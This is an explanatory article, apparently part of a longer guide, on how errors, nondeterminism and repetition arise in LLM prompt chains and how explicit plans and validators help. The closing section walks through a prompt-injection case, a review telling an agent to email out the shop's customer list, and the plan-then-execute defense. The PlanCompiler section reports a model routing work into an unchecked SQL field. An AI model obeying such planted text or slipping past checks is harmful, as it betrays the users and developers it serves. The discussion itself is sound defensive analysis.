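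In a test on only 30 news articles, the models also steadily lost facts when asked to rephrase a text while keeping its full meaning. In translation, a lower temperature and stricter instructions not to add, omit or change anything both reduced the damage. At a temperature close to zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds of French translation and hardly any after that, probably because it had reached wording that came back unchanged from each round. Later rounds would not restore the facts it had already lost.

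Mohamed and colleagues tested models with at most nine billion parameters. Laban, Schnabel and Neville ran a similar test in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026) with 19 models, including the strongest of the time. They collected documents from 52 fields of work and wrote pairs of edits that undo each other, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them. Each edit was a separate call that received the current documents. After ten of these round trips, a perfect model would have returned the original. Software written for each type of document scored how much of the original content had survived.

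| Model | After one round trip | After ten round trips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |

GPT-5.4 is 16 months newer than the version of GPT-4o in this test and preserved almost five times as much content, but it still lost more than a quarter. In a longer test of 50 round trips, its score fell below 60% and was still dropping. The amount lost depended heavily on the type of document, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss.

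The losses were smaller than the simple model predicts. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining content on every round trip, only 56% would have survived ten of them. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of all losses came from large failures, meaning round trips that lost at least ten points. For GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had such a failure on the first round trip. At a constant, independent rate, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth, but only 55% did. This difference would be expected if some documents and edits are much harder than others. The test also repeated edits when a document had fewer than ten pairs, so a model sometimes got an edit it had already handled.

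Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly kept it but altered it incorrectly. An altered amount in a ledger is harder to spot than a missing row, so a reviewer is more likely to miss the strongest models' errors. Laban and colleagues found that splitting, merging and classifying were among the hardest operations for GPT-5.2, the model they examined on this point. The shop's grouping step involves similar operations.

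Longer documents lowered scores more as the round trips accumulated. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and by 3.6 points after ten. Removing related but unnecessary files from the prompt raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving a later step the source material can therefore help it repair errors, but including everything available may cause new ones.

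### When later models correct earlier ones

In the rewriting experiments, the models received the altered text without the original. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), every model received the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers ran 250 chains of two models and 250 of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, on ten topics including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Software split each answer into claims and scored how poorly supported they were, from 0 (fully supported) to 1. It based the scores on a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgment.

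In the three-model chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one answer to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.8% |
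| Otherwise changed | 1.6% |

Repair was therefore much more common than amplification. But these shares don't give *e* and *r* in the repair model, because the table omits true claims that stayed true. Jamshidi and colleagues use an equation of the same form, in which the hallucination score levels off in a long chain, but they leave estimating its coefficients to future work.

Despite the improvement, factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769, probably because later models removed or distorted some true claims along with the false ones. A single model that could consult external documents had a worse hallucination score (0.352) than the chain but better accuracy (0.815).

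LLaMA-3-70B's average score across the whole experiment exactly matches the average for the last answers in the three-model chains, and GPT-5.3's exactly matches the average for all the first answers. GPT-5.3 must therefore always have run first and LLaMA last. Some of the apparent repair in the main comparison may simply reflect LLaMA's lower hallucination scores.

Jamshidi and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison of all six orders of the three models, which helps to separate the two effects. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with LLaMA last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first, so seeing the other models' answers seems to have helped it. Its improvement of 0.08 to 0.09 is a little over half of the 0.15 drop in the main experiment. This is only a rough estimate because the paper doesn't give the number of runs for each order.

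The topics also made errors easier to repair. A model given a false claim about photosynthesis has the original question in its prompt, and its training data probably included the right answer many times. It couldn't have learned from training how many of the shop's customers complained about leaks in March, so it couldn't use its training to correct an error in that number.

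## Why does a chain's quality vary, and why does its text repeat?

Suppose the manager of the kitchen shop runs the chain twice on the same 200 reviews. One report might open with leaking kettle lids and the other with noisy blenders. Within either report, two sections might describe the same leaking lid in almost the same words. The variation and the repetition have different causes, and a developer who reduces the variation by requiring every output to take the same form may increase the repetition.

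### How a small difference grows

A model predicts each token from the text so far, so one different word near the start can change the rest of the answer. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an invented example of a customer service system deciding how to handle a refund request. At a temperature of 1, the system has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, a 20.2% chance of passing the case to a person, a 14.2% chance of asking the customer a question and a 1.9% chance of refusing. Two runs would choose the same action 47% of the time, compared with 76% at a temperature of 0.5.

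A prompt chain runs its steps in a fixed order, so the system can't depart from that order in this way, but the text passed between steps still varies. The extraction step might summarize the same complaint as "lid leaks when full" on Monday and "kettle unusable when full" on Tuesday. The grouping step could then file it under leaks on Monday and under faulty kettles on Tuesday, even if that step always returned the same output for the same input.

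Developers can control some of this variation by reusing a seed, the starting number from which a formula generates the random-looking draws. The same seed produces the same draws as long as the prompt, model and settings stay the same. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a database or web page from changing between runs, or control the conditions on a company's servers.

### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

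Answers to the same prompt can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Suiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* recounts a test in which researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

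The company published its explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The company says that nearly all model services vary mainly because their load, and so the batch size, keeps changing (quoted in Willison, 2025). The shop's report could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

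Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's choice of token. They ran texts through a small Qwen model one at a time and then in batches of 32. The model's top choice changed in 62 of 32,640 cases (0.19%), and only where the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart. Nothing changed when they ran the texts one at a time again as a check.

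A rate of 0.19% per token adds up quickly, just as errors add up over the steps of a chain. If the changes were independent, a 400-token answer would have about a 53% chance of containing at least one. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere when the model processed the problems in a batch rather than alone.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then trained the model to leave a wider gap between its two best scores. This reduced the share of differing answers to 38.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Calculating with more precise numbers eliminated the changes in the token test but took roughly twice the memory and computation. Software can also keep the order of the additions the same whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown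 of 34% for one such system. These remedies require control over the model or the server, which a developer who pays for calls to a company's model usually doesn't have.

A developer who tests only one length of text can also wrongly conclude that a model is perfectly repeatable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on the gap between the two best scores with texts of 512 tokens. With texts of 384 tokens and batches of 8 or 16, it changed the gap at about 54% of the steps.

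Rounding also matters when the temperature is above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that small differences in token probabilities can then significantly affect the text. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this, because the same random number can select a different token if the probabilities shift slightly.

### Does a model find the same structure twice?

The manager may not care if two runs only word a complaint differently, but it is more serious if they find different complaints. Sarkar (2026) tested something similar in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* by asking models to read a prompt and list its rules, conditions and other parts, each with its own identifier. This list is an intermediate representation because other software could use it to check or run the prompt.

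Sarkar sent each of 22 prompts to a model between two and five times, with caching off so that the software couldn't return a stored answer. To compare two runs, Sarkar divided the number of identifiers in both lists by the number in either list:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two runs each return ten identifiers and share eight of them, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Average overlap for the eight models in the study ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. In 72% of the 127 prompt-model combinations, the runs did not all return the same set of identifiers.

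This test was fairly easy because the prompts already contained labels for much of their structure. For instance, one prompt for sorting support tickets had a line naming a rule about urgency, and the model was supposed to copy that name. Each model reported copying between 64% and 100% of the items it returned.

Sarkar then gave eleven models 19 real, unlabeled prompts from public software projects and ran each up to three times. Average overlap was only 0.22, and in 15% of the combinations, the runs had no identifier in common. Some of these differences could be harmless, because without labels two runs might give the same rule different names. But when Sarkar removed prefixes and differences in punctuation, which wouldn't catch synonyms, the average rose only to 0.25. Two runs returned the same number of items only 20% of the time. The lower overlap can't be attributed to the missing labels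 alone, because the second test also used different prompts and mostly different models.

Larger models were not reliably more stable. On the 18 prompts that both completed, gpt-oss:120b had an overlap of 0.39 and the smaller gpt-oss:20b had 0.77. The larger of two Mistral models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A stable model is not necessarily accurate. The first test had labels, so Sarkar could check the models' answers against them. The larger Mistral model had a slightly higher overlap than the smaller one (0.80 against 0.77) but found only 84% of the labeled items, while the smaller one found 94%. If a model makes the same mistake every time, a developer who measures only repeatability would count that as a success.

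Sarkar also warns against reading too much into the model ranking. The most stable model, minimax-m2.1, completed only three prompts. When Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts, gpt-oss:120b stayed in last place 99% of the time, but the top two models kept their places only 68% of the time.

### When one step changes, the others have to cope

The service that hosted four of the eight models in Sarkar's first test withdrew them on July 15, 2026, about a month after the measurements. If the shop had used one of them for its extraction step, the developer would have had to switch models. The grouping prompt would then have received different lists of complaints, and it could have started working badly even though nobody had edited it.

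Editing a prompt can have the same effect. While developing *PromptChainer* in 2022, Wu and colleagues noticed that a small change to one prompt could make a step return a numbered list instead of short phrases, which broke the steps after it. The participant who picked from three story outlines had a later step expand each point of the chosen outline into a paragraph. To end the story with "The End," he had the first step add those words as the outline's last point. The later step expanded them like any other point, producing a paragraph that repeated "The End" over and over. He fixed this by removing the words from the outline and using ordinary code to add them to the finished story.

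Neither prompt was wrong by itself. The participants had drafted their prompts before the session, but most changed them substantially once they saw the steps working together. A current model would probably handle "The End" better than LaMDA did.

Interactions between prompts make a chain hard to tune when the developer can score only the final output. If the manager gives the shop's report six out of ten, the developer can't tell from the score which of the four prompts to improve. Trying alternatives takes many runs, because five versions of each prompt make 625 combinations, and testing any of them means running the whole chain. The developer could tune each prompt separately, but would need to know what makes a list of themes useful to the later steps.

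In *ADOPT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to tune all the prompts together. Their method runs the chain on examples with known answers and separates the successes from the failures. A language model infers from the successes how each step contributes to the final answer. For each failure, it describes what is wrong with the final answer, turns this into advice for every step, and writes a better version of each step's output. The system uses these improved outputs as examples for tuning each step's prompt, which produces several candidate prompts per step. It then searches for a good combination by running the full chain.

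Zhao and colleagues tested the method on five chains, using Qwen2.5-72B at temperature zero. Accuracy on a five-step fact-checking chain rose from 55% with the initial prompts to 71%, while the best competing tuning method reached 65%. On a two-step chain that searches for information and answers a question, accuracy rose from 52% to 69%, compared with 63% for the best competing method.

Removing the search over combinations of prompts lowered accuracy to 66% on fact-checking and 62% on question answering. Removing the analysis of how each step contributes lowered it slightly less. Prompts that looked better individually did not always work best together, and sometimes keeping an old prompt worked better than replacing it with an improved one.

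Tuning the fact-checking chain used 43 million tokens and took almost 11 hours. A developer who replaces a model might have to repeat some or all of the tuning, because a different combination of prompts could work better with the new model. The published accuracies are averages over three runs, so they don't show whether tuning makes individual runs more consistent.

### Where repeated text comes from

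A chain's text can repeat because the software copies the same source text into many outputs, or because the model reuses stock phrases. Two calls might also make the same points because neither receives the other's output.

The most detailed measurement comes from *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026), which analyzed the output of a system that extracts information from 167,034 patient histories in published case reports. For every patient, one language model produced ten kinds of text, including a summary, a list of medications, questions with reasoned answers, and recommendations. A second model checked each item against the history. The output totaled 2.51 billion tokens, about 24 times as many as the histories contain.

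Lazem and Teahan sorted every field in the output by where its text came from:

| Type of text | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|
| Source text copied into individual items | 67.5% |
| Generated text identical to an earlier field | 11.9% |
| Unique text (the histories and the first occurrence of each generated field) | 10.9% |
| Identifiers, categories and other labels | 9.7% |

The text repeats because the software was designed to attach the patient's history, or a passage from it, to each extracted item so that both models could consult the evidence. It did this about 43 times per patient on average. In one typical item, two copies of the history made up 72% of the text, and the extracted fact made up 0.3%.

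This kind of repetition is easy to remove. The model didn't write the copies, so generating them took almost no computation. Storing each history once and referring to it elsewhere would shrink the files from about 10 gigabytes to 2.5 without losing information. If the shop's developer decides to attach the reviews to every complaint, attaching review numbers instead would take much less text and work just as well, as long as the program can look up a review when a step needs it.

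The model itself produced the second kind of repetition. Of all the free text it generated, 64% was identical to something it had already written for the same patient or another one. The amount varied greatly with the type of output:

| Type of output | Copied source text | Repeated generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with reasoned answers | 81.0% | 9.7% |
| Relations between medical terms | 80.0% | 7.0% |
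| Recommendations | 0% | 70.6% |
| Risks | 0% | 68.1% |
| Medications | 0% | 25.9% |
| Summaries | 0% | 0.0005% |

The same models processed the same patients in every row, so repetition is not inevitable when a language model extracts information. Lazem and Teahan suggest that rigid output formats make the model more likely to reuse phrases and standard justifications. If so, a template or a strict schema could make a chain's output both more uniform and more repetitive. But they say they did not separate the effects of the format, the prompts and the model's own tendencies. That would require running the same task with and without the format.

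The contrast between recommendations and summaries also depends partly on how repeats were counted. A field counted as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one. Summaries averaged about 290 tokens, and two texts of that length will almost never match word for word, even if they share many phrases. Checking a sample of the generated text for near matches hardly changed the overall result, but that check would still miss two summaries that share only a few sentences.

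Lazem and Teahan also compressed the text to look for shared phrasing, since predictable text can be stored in less space. They found that the summaries shrank by 81%, and attribute this to similar wording and structure across patients. This is weak evidence that the summaries are unusually formulaic, because the unique text in the whole collection, including the original case reports, shrank by 85% with the same software.

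Some of the repetition is also appropriate. If a thousand patients take the same drug, its name should appear a thousand times in the lists of medications. A diagnosis may belong in both a patient's summary and the list of risks. Lazem and Teahan argue that strict formats leave the model less room to invent things, and that loosening them just to vary the wording could make the output less faithful to the source. They did not test this trade-off either.

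Repeated text is less useful for training another model. Lazem and Teahan trained a small medical model on equal amounts of the original text and a version without repeats. Removing the repeats raised its score for recognizing diseases from 0.672 to 0.701 on one benchmark and from 0.603 to 0.617 on another. In a report like the shop's, repetition mostly wastes the reader's time. If the developer uses one template sentence for every theme, twelve sections will open the same way, but the manager may prefer that because it makes the numbers easy to compare.

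### Does it help to show a step what others have written?

In the *PromptChainer* study, the storytelling chain wrote each paragraph in a separate call that received only one point of the outline and none of the other paragraphs. Each paragraph made sense by itself, but the story began with a character named Morris who hated eating flies and ended by suggesting that nothing tasted as good as flies. Similarly, if the shop drafted each section separately, the sections on kettles and leaks could both tell the story of the leaking lid, or give different numbers for it.

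An obvious fix is to include the earlier text in each new prompt. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, tested a related idea by having models attempt the same task several times, either independently or in sequence. In the sequential version, each new prompt included the earlier answers and an instruction to produce something different, but did not indicate whether those answers were correct.

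Le Bronnec and Yokota counted how many different useful results the attempts produced in total. They used four models, each with thinking on and off, and gave each version twenty attempts for designing molecules and five for everything else.

| Task | Average change when later attempts received earlier ones | Setups that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules | +16.0% | 6 of 8 |
| Searching for evidence | +8.3% | 8 of 8 |
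| Finding software bugs | +0.7% | 4 of 8 |
| Listing possible diagnoses | −7.9% | 1 of 8 |
| Repairing software | −11.5% | 0 of 8 |

In the evidence task, the models searched for passages that supported different parts of an answer. Seeing the earlier searches helped them cover more parts in every setup, though six of the eight picked a smaller share of relevant passages per attempt. This trade-off makes sense if somebody will sort through the passages later.

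For diagnoses, the models listed up to seven possible explanations of a patient's symptoms per attempt. Coverage was the share of a doctor's list that they found over five attempts. It fell in seven of the eight setups, and the average share of correct diagnoses per attempt fell from about 22% to 12%. The share of correct diagnoses may have fallen because the doctors' lists were short, with a median of eight medical concepts, so a model that had to keep finding something new soon turned to implausible diagnoses. The experiment doesn't establish why coverage also fell.

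Raising the temperature was a more dependable way to get variety from independent attempts. Going from 0.6 to 1.2 increased the number of different useful results in 38 of 40 comparisons, although the average attempt got worse in 25 of those. The variation that makes the shop's report unpredictable is therefore useful when someone wants several alternatives.

In Le Bronnec and Yokota's sequences, every attempt had the same task, and the researchers pooled all the results at the end. A prompt chain can instead have distinct steps. In the shop's chain, the calls that draft the sections on blenders and kettles already have different subjects, so neither has to find a new answer to the same question. Each call would use the earlier sections to avoid repeating or contradicting them. That might make the extra text more useful than it was for diagnoses, but any mistake in an earlier section would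 also be in the next call's prompt. The developer could instead give each call an outline of the whole report, which shows what the other sections will cover without including their prose.

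## What is an explicit intermediate plan, and how is one checked and run?

The shop's developer could write the outline for the drafting calls as a few sentences of prose, or a model could produce it as a structured record that lists each section, the complaints it covers and the order of the calls. Such a record is an explicit plan. Because its parts have fixed names and positions, ordinary code can inspect it before a model drafts any of the report. How much the code can check depends on the form of the plan.

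### From prose outline to program

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes systems in which a model writes a complete plan and a separate component then carries it out. The plan can be a numbered list in ordinary language, a JSON record (text with named fields) or a graph showing which steps depend on which. The separate component can be another model, which may depart from the plan, or deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input.

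| Form | What the shop's plan would look like | What code can check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Prose outline | "Start with leaks, then cover noisy blenders" | Very little |
| Labeled text | A few lines per step, each starting with a fixed label | Whether each step has all its lines |
| JSON record | Named fields for each section's title and complaints | Missing fields, wrong types, identifiers that don't exist |
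| Typed graph | Connected steps that declare what they take and return | Also whether each output fits the next step's input |
| Program | A short script with variables, conditions and loops | Also whether each value exists before a step uses it, and where data can go |

Plans written in prose are the hardest to check. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) had models write plans for web tasks as sequences, checklists, pseudocode or narratives for a model to follow. None of these formats needs to be precise enough for a program to run. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a model translates a prose plan into a formal description of states and actions, which software can then test against formal rules. But the software tests only the translation, so a translation error could make a bad plan pass or a good one fail.

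Labeling the parts of a prose plan makes it easier to check without converting it to structured data. *SPIN* (2026), a planning system for industrial tasks, requires four labeled lines per step: the task, the agent that will do it, the steps it depends on and the expected output. Code checks the lines and returns a list of errors that a model can use to repair the plan.

*SPA* (2026) treats the plan as a small program. Its validator checks that each variable a step uses was defined by an earlier step. Before anything runs, the software can also work out where each piece of data will go. If a step fails, the system stops rather than trying to repair the plan.

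Some agents never write a complete plan. They alternate between writing a thought and taking an action, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), software can check the correctness of such a sequence only after the model has produced all of it. The survey describes graphs as the best form of plan for checking a system before it goes into use.

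### A plan for the complaints report

Suppose the shop's extraction step has found only four complaints. Ordinary code gives each one an identifier, and a model then plans the report:

```json
{
  "complaints": [
    {"id": "c1", "review": 12, "text": "Kettle lid leaks when full"},
    {"id": "c2", "review": 31, "text": "Coffee machine tank drips"},
    {"id": "c3", "review": 47, "text": "Blender is too loud"},
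    {"id": "c4", "review": 58, "text": "Toaster lever snapped off"}
  ],
  "steps": [
    {"id": "s1", "operation": "draft", "title": "Leaks", "inputs": ["c1", "c2"]},
    {"id": "s2", "operation": "draft", "title": "Noise", "inputs": ["c3"]},
    {"id": "s3", "operation": "draft", "title": "Breakages", "inputs": ["c4"]},
    {"id": "s4", "operation": "join", "inputs": ["s1", "s2", "s3"]}
  ]
}
```

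The code supplies the list of complaints, and the model writes only the steps. The developer wants every complaint to appear in exactly one section, so a few lines of code count how many drafting steps use each complaint's identifier. The code rejects the plan if any count is not one, or if a step uses an identifier that isn't on the list.

| Change to the plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Add c1 to "Breakages" as well | Rejected, because c1 is in two sections |
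| Leave c4 out of "Breakages" | Rejected, because c4 is in no section |
| Add c9 to "Noise" | Rejected, because c9 does not exist |
| Swap c2 and c3 | Accepted |

The last change puts the loud blender under "Leaks" and the dripping coffee machine under "Noise." Every complaint is still in exactly one section, so the plan passes. The code only compares identifiers, so it can't detect that these two complaints are in the wrong sections. It also can't detect a complaint that the extraction step missed, because it checks the plan only against the four complaints on the list.

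The plan still helps with the miscount described earlier, where the grouping step reported 14 leaks when there were only 9. Code can now count the identifiers under "Leaks" and put the number in the report. The number could still be wrong if the model put a complaint in the wrong section, but the manager could find the misplaced complaint by looking up the identifiers.

A schema alone could not enforce the rule, so comparing the sections requires ordinary code. JSON Schema, a widely used schema language, has a keyword that forbids duplicates within one list (JSON Schema, *Unique Array Items*), but the shop's rule applies across several lists. A validator for the language does not look up data elsewhere in the same document, according to *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard that is still a work in progress.

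Model providers can enforce some rules while the model is writing. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes software that turns a schema into a grammar and restricts the model to tokens the grammar allows. The shop could use this to permit only the identifiers c1 to c4. The service doesn't support the keyword that forbids duplicates. The output may also break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit, and the model may return a permitted value with different capitalization, such as "C1" for "c1."

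### Valid plans with wrong contents

The duplicate complaint is a structural error, and the misplaced blender is a semantic one. Semantic errors can be rare or common even when every output passes the structural checks. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), three models handled food orders under an enforced schema. All their outputs had a valid form, but the content was right in only 81.3% of them for GPT-OSS 120B, 36.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.0% for the very small Gemma-2-2B. Gemma accepted an order for satay noodles that it should have rejected because of an allergy.

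Enforcing the schema raised Llama's share of valid outputs from 68.7% to 100%, but did not produce a statistically significant gain in correct outputs. GPT-OSS produced only valid outputs with or without enforcement, and did slightly better without it, at 83.0%.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found a similar gap when models had to extract information into JSON. Nearly all the models produced valid JSON, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was text and 23.7% when it was audio.

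Enforcing a schema can cause errors in small models. In one test in *The Constraint Tax* (2026), calls to software tools had a valid form with or without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share that worked correctly by 43.5 percentage points. In another test, accuracy was 26.8% with a schema that allowed only the answer and 40.7% when the constraint was applied later. The paper recommends tracking how many outputs are valid but wrong, since measuring only validity would miss these errors.

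Developers of such systems generally acknowledge this limit. Google's *Structured outputs* tells users to prepare for outputs that fit the schema but have the wrong meaning. *FindLink* (2026), which assesses possible connections between scientific findings, checks that a plan has no circular dependencies and refers only to available evidence. It describes the resulting status as an assessment of the material supplied "rather than a certificate of scientific truth."

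### How PlanCompiler turns a plan into a program

PlanCompiler (April 2026) is a system for data-processing jobs, such as reading a table, filtering it and saving the result. A language model writes the plan, and deterministic code does the rest. Its project page, *Deterministic Compilation for Structured LLM Workflows*, presents this as a way to stop errors from accumulating across steps.

The system starts with a registry of 25 operations, called nodes. Each node is code the developer has written in advance, with a declared input type, output type and list of required settings. For example, the filtering node takes a table and returns a table, and its one required setting is the condition for keeping a row.

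The model receives the user's task and the descriptions of all the nodes. In a single call, it returns a JSON plan that names the nodes to use, their settings and the connections between them. A validator then runs seven checks:

| Check | Example of a plan that fails |
|---|---|
| Every node exists | The plan uses a node that isn't in the registry |
| Every connection is valid | A connection leads to a step that isn't in the plan |
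| Types match | A node that needs a table receives a database connection |
| There are no cycles | Two steps each need the other's output first |
| No step is disconnected | Nothing connects a sorting step to the rest of the plan |
| The number of inputs is right | Two tables go into a node that accepts one |
| Required settings are present | A sorting step doesn't give a direction |

If a plan fails any check, the system rejects it and stops. Otherwise, a compiler puts the nodes in order, copies their code from the templates and adds lines that pass each result to the next node. For a task such as "keep employees who earn more than 40,000 and save the list," the program contains the template code for each operation and the number 40,000 from the plan. The system makes no further model calls, so the same plan always produces the same program.

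The validator can check that a required setting is present, but not that its value matches the user's request. In an earlier version, the sorting node had a default direction, and some jobs that should have sorted from high to low ran in the wrong order without anyone noticing. The developer then made the direction a required setting. The validator now rejects a plan that leaves it out, but it would still accept "ascending" when the user had asked for descending order.

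*IR2Solve* (2026) uses a similar design for optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. One model call turns a description of the problem into a structured record, and a compiler then checks the record and translates it for a solver. A user can trace each rule in the solver back to its entry in the record. The paper notes that this doesn't guarantee the model interpreted the problem correctly. It doesn't compare the compiler with a model doing the same translation, so it makes no claim about how much the compiler improves accuracy.

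### What happened on 300 tasks

PlanCompiler's developer compared it with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which each wrote a Python program directly from the task description. PlanCompiler used a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, to write its plans. Every method attempted each of the 300 tasks three times at temperature zero, and a task counted as a success only if all three attempts passed.

| Set of 50 tasks | PlanCompiler | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
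|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 operations | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| 5–8 operations | 50 | 36 | 23 |
| 8–10 operations | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| More than 10 operations | 48 | 38 | 36 |
| Missing values, data types and column names | 44 | 20 | 26 |
| Saving to a database and reading back | 42 | 36 | 45 |
| Total | 278 | 202 | 187 |

*The project page gives slightly different baseline figures for the second and third sets, which don't add up to its own totals.*

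PlanCompiler failed on 22 tasks. In nine of them, the validator rejected the plan because the model had confused a database connection with a file or a table. The system produced no output for these nine tasks, so it didn't give a wrong answer.

The other 13 plans passed every check and ran without an error message, but their tasks still failed. They all involved counting rows by group. The registry has an aggregation node for this, which always names its result "count," but the model instead wrote the calculation into a query in SQL, a database language. PlanCompiler accepts any SQL text without checking it. The result had a column called "COUNT(\*)" where the benchmark required "count."

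The project page calls this constraint evasion and argues that a model will generally put work into whatever part of a plan is not checked. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one planning model and one registry. SQL is also a standard way to count rows in a database, so the model may have chosen it because it was familiar. The SQL field accounts for 13 of the 22 remaining failures, and for only three of the eight in the database set, although the project page describes it as the source of nearly all of them.

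Even if the explanation is simpler, a free-text field in a plan can still contain a small program that the structural checks don't cover. The filtering node's condition is one such field. If the shop's plan also had a field for "additional instructions," a model could put half the report in it.

### How much of the gain comes from the plan?

Both baselines wrote a whole program in one model call, so neither was a prompt chain. The experiment compares using a plan with ready-made code to using a single prompt, so it can't show that a plan works better than passing text through several calls.

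The comparison also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the ready-made code. About 12% of GPT-4.1's failures came from importing software that didn't exist or calling functions incorrectly, and another 15% came from using an outdated version of a database library. The developer had already dealt with such problems when writing the templates. Letting GPT-4.1 write programs with the same 25 functions would have shown how much the templates help by themselves.

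The tasks also suited PlanCompiler because its developer wrote them to match the registry. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures broke the rule about column names by giving a column of counts a name other than the required one, such as "frequency" or "total." If the benchmark had accepted any sensible name, and nothing else was wrong with those outputs, GPT-4.1 would have succeeded on about 246 tasks and PlanCompiler on 291, reducing PlanCompiler's lead from 76 tasks to 45.

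The results don't support blaming the baselines' failures on errors that built up over long jobs. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 76% of tasks in both the shortest and the longest set, and Claude did better on the longest tasks than on the shortest. If errors in each operation were independent, the simple compounding formula would give GPT-4.1 a success rate of about 50% with ten operations, based on its 76% with about four. A model that writes a whole program at once can plan for later operations while writing earlier ones, which a step in a prompt chain can't do. The operations in these tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

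PlanCompiler also appears cheaper. Planning all the tasks cost $0.36, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude. But PlanCompiler used more tokens than GPT-4.1, about 4,400 per task compared with 1,180, mainly because each prompt included the whole registry. At GPT-4.1's prices, the plans would have cost roughly twice as much as the code. The developer argues that being able to use a cheaper model is part of the achievement, since choosing from a registry is easier than writing a program. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test GPT-4o-mini writing code directly or GPT-4.1 writing plans. PlanCompiler took 9.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 5.1 for GPT-4.1 and 16.2 for Claude.

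These figures also leave out the work of building the registry. If a job needs an operation that isn't in the registry, the model can't write a valid plan for it. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), which applies a similar design to questions about company databases, describes this as moving work to development time. It suggests that having a model write the query directly may be better for simple questions or unfamiliar databases.

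The evidence therefore supports only the claim that, for data-processing jobs a registry covers, one planning call followed by deterministic code can be more reliable than asking a stronger model for a complete program. The shop's report would benefit less, because nobody can write a template in advance for grouping complaints or summarizing them well. Code could check the plan and join the sections, but a model would still have to write them.

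### What a plan protects from hostile text

A plan can also limit the damage from a prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions. For example, someone could post a kettle review containing an instruction to email the shop's customer list to an outside address. An agent might send the list if it has access to it, has an email tool, and chooses its next action after reading the reviews.

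*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense called plan-then-execute. The model chooses all its actions before it reads any outside text, and the software then runs only those actions. In the paper's example, an assistant has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan has two actions, reading today's calendar and then sending an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third action, because the software runs only the actions the model chose before reading the calendar.

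The entry can still change what the email says, because its text comes from the calendar. The address is safe only because the plan already contains it. If the user had asked the assistant to email whoever organized the three o'clock meeting, the address would also have come from the calendar, and an attacker could have supplied it. A fixed plan therefore protects the choice and order of actions and any settings it already contains, but not the data or settings that the system fills in later.

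When a plan is written matters as much as the plan itself. The shop's JSON plan offers less protection than the calendar plan because the model writes it after the extraction step has read the reviews. Text from a hostile review could survive extraction and lead the model to invent a section title or put complaints in the wrong place, but it could not add an email step if the code accepts only "draft" and "join." The shop's original prompt chain has much the same protection, since the developer fixed its four steps before any customer wrote a review.

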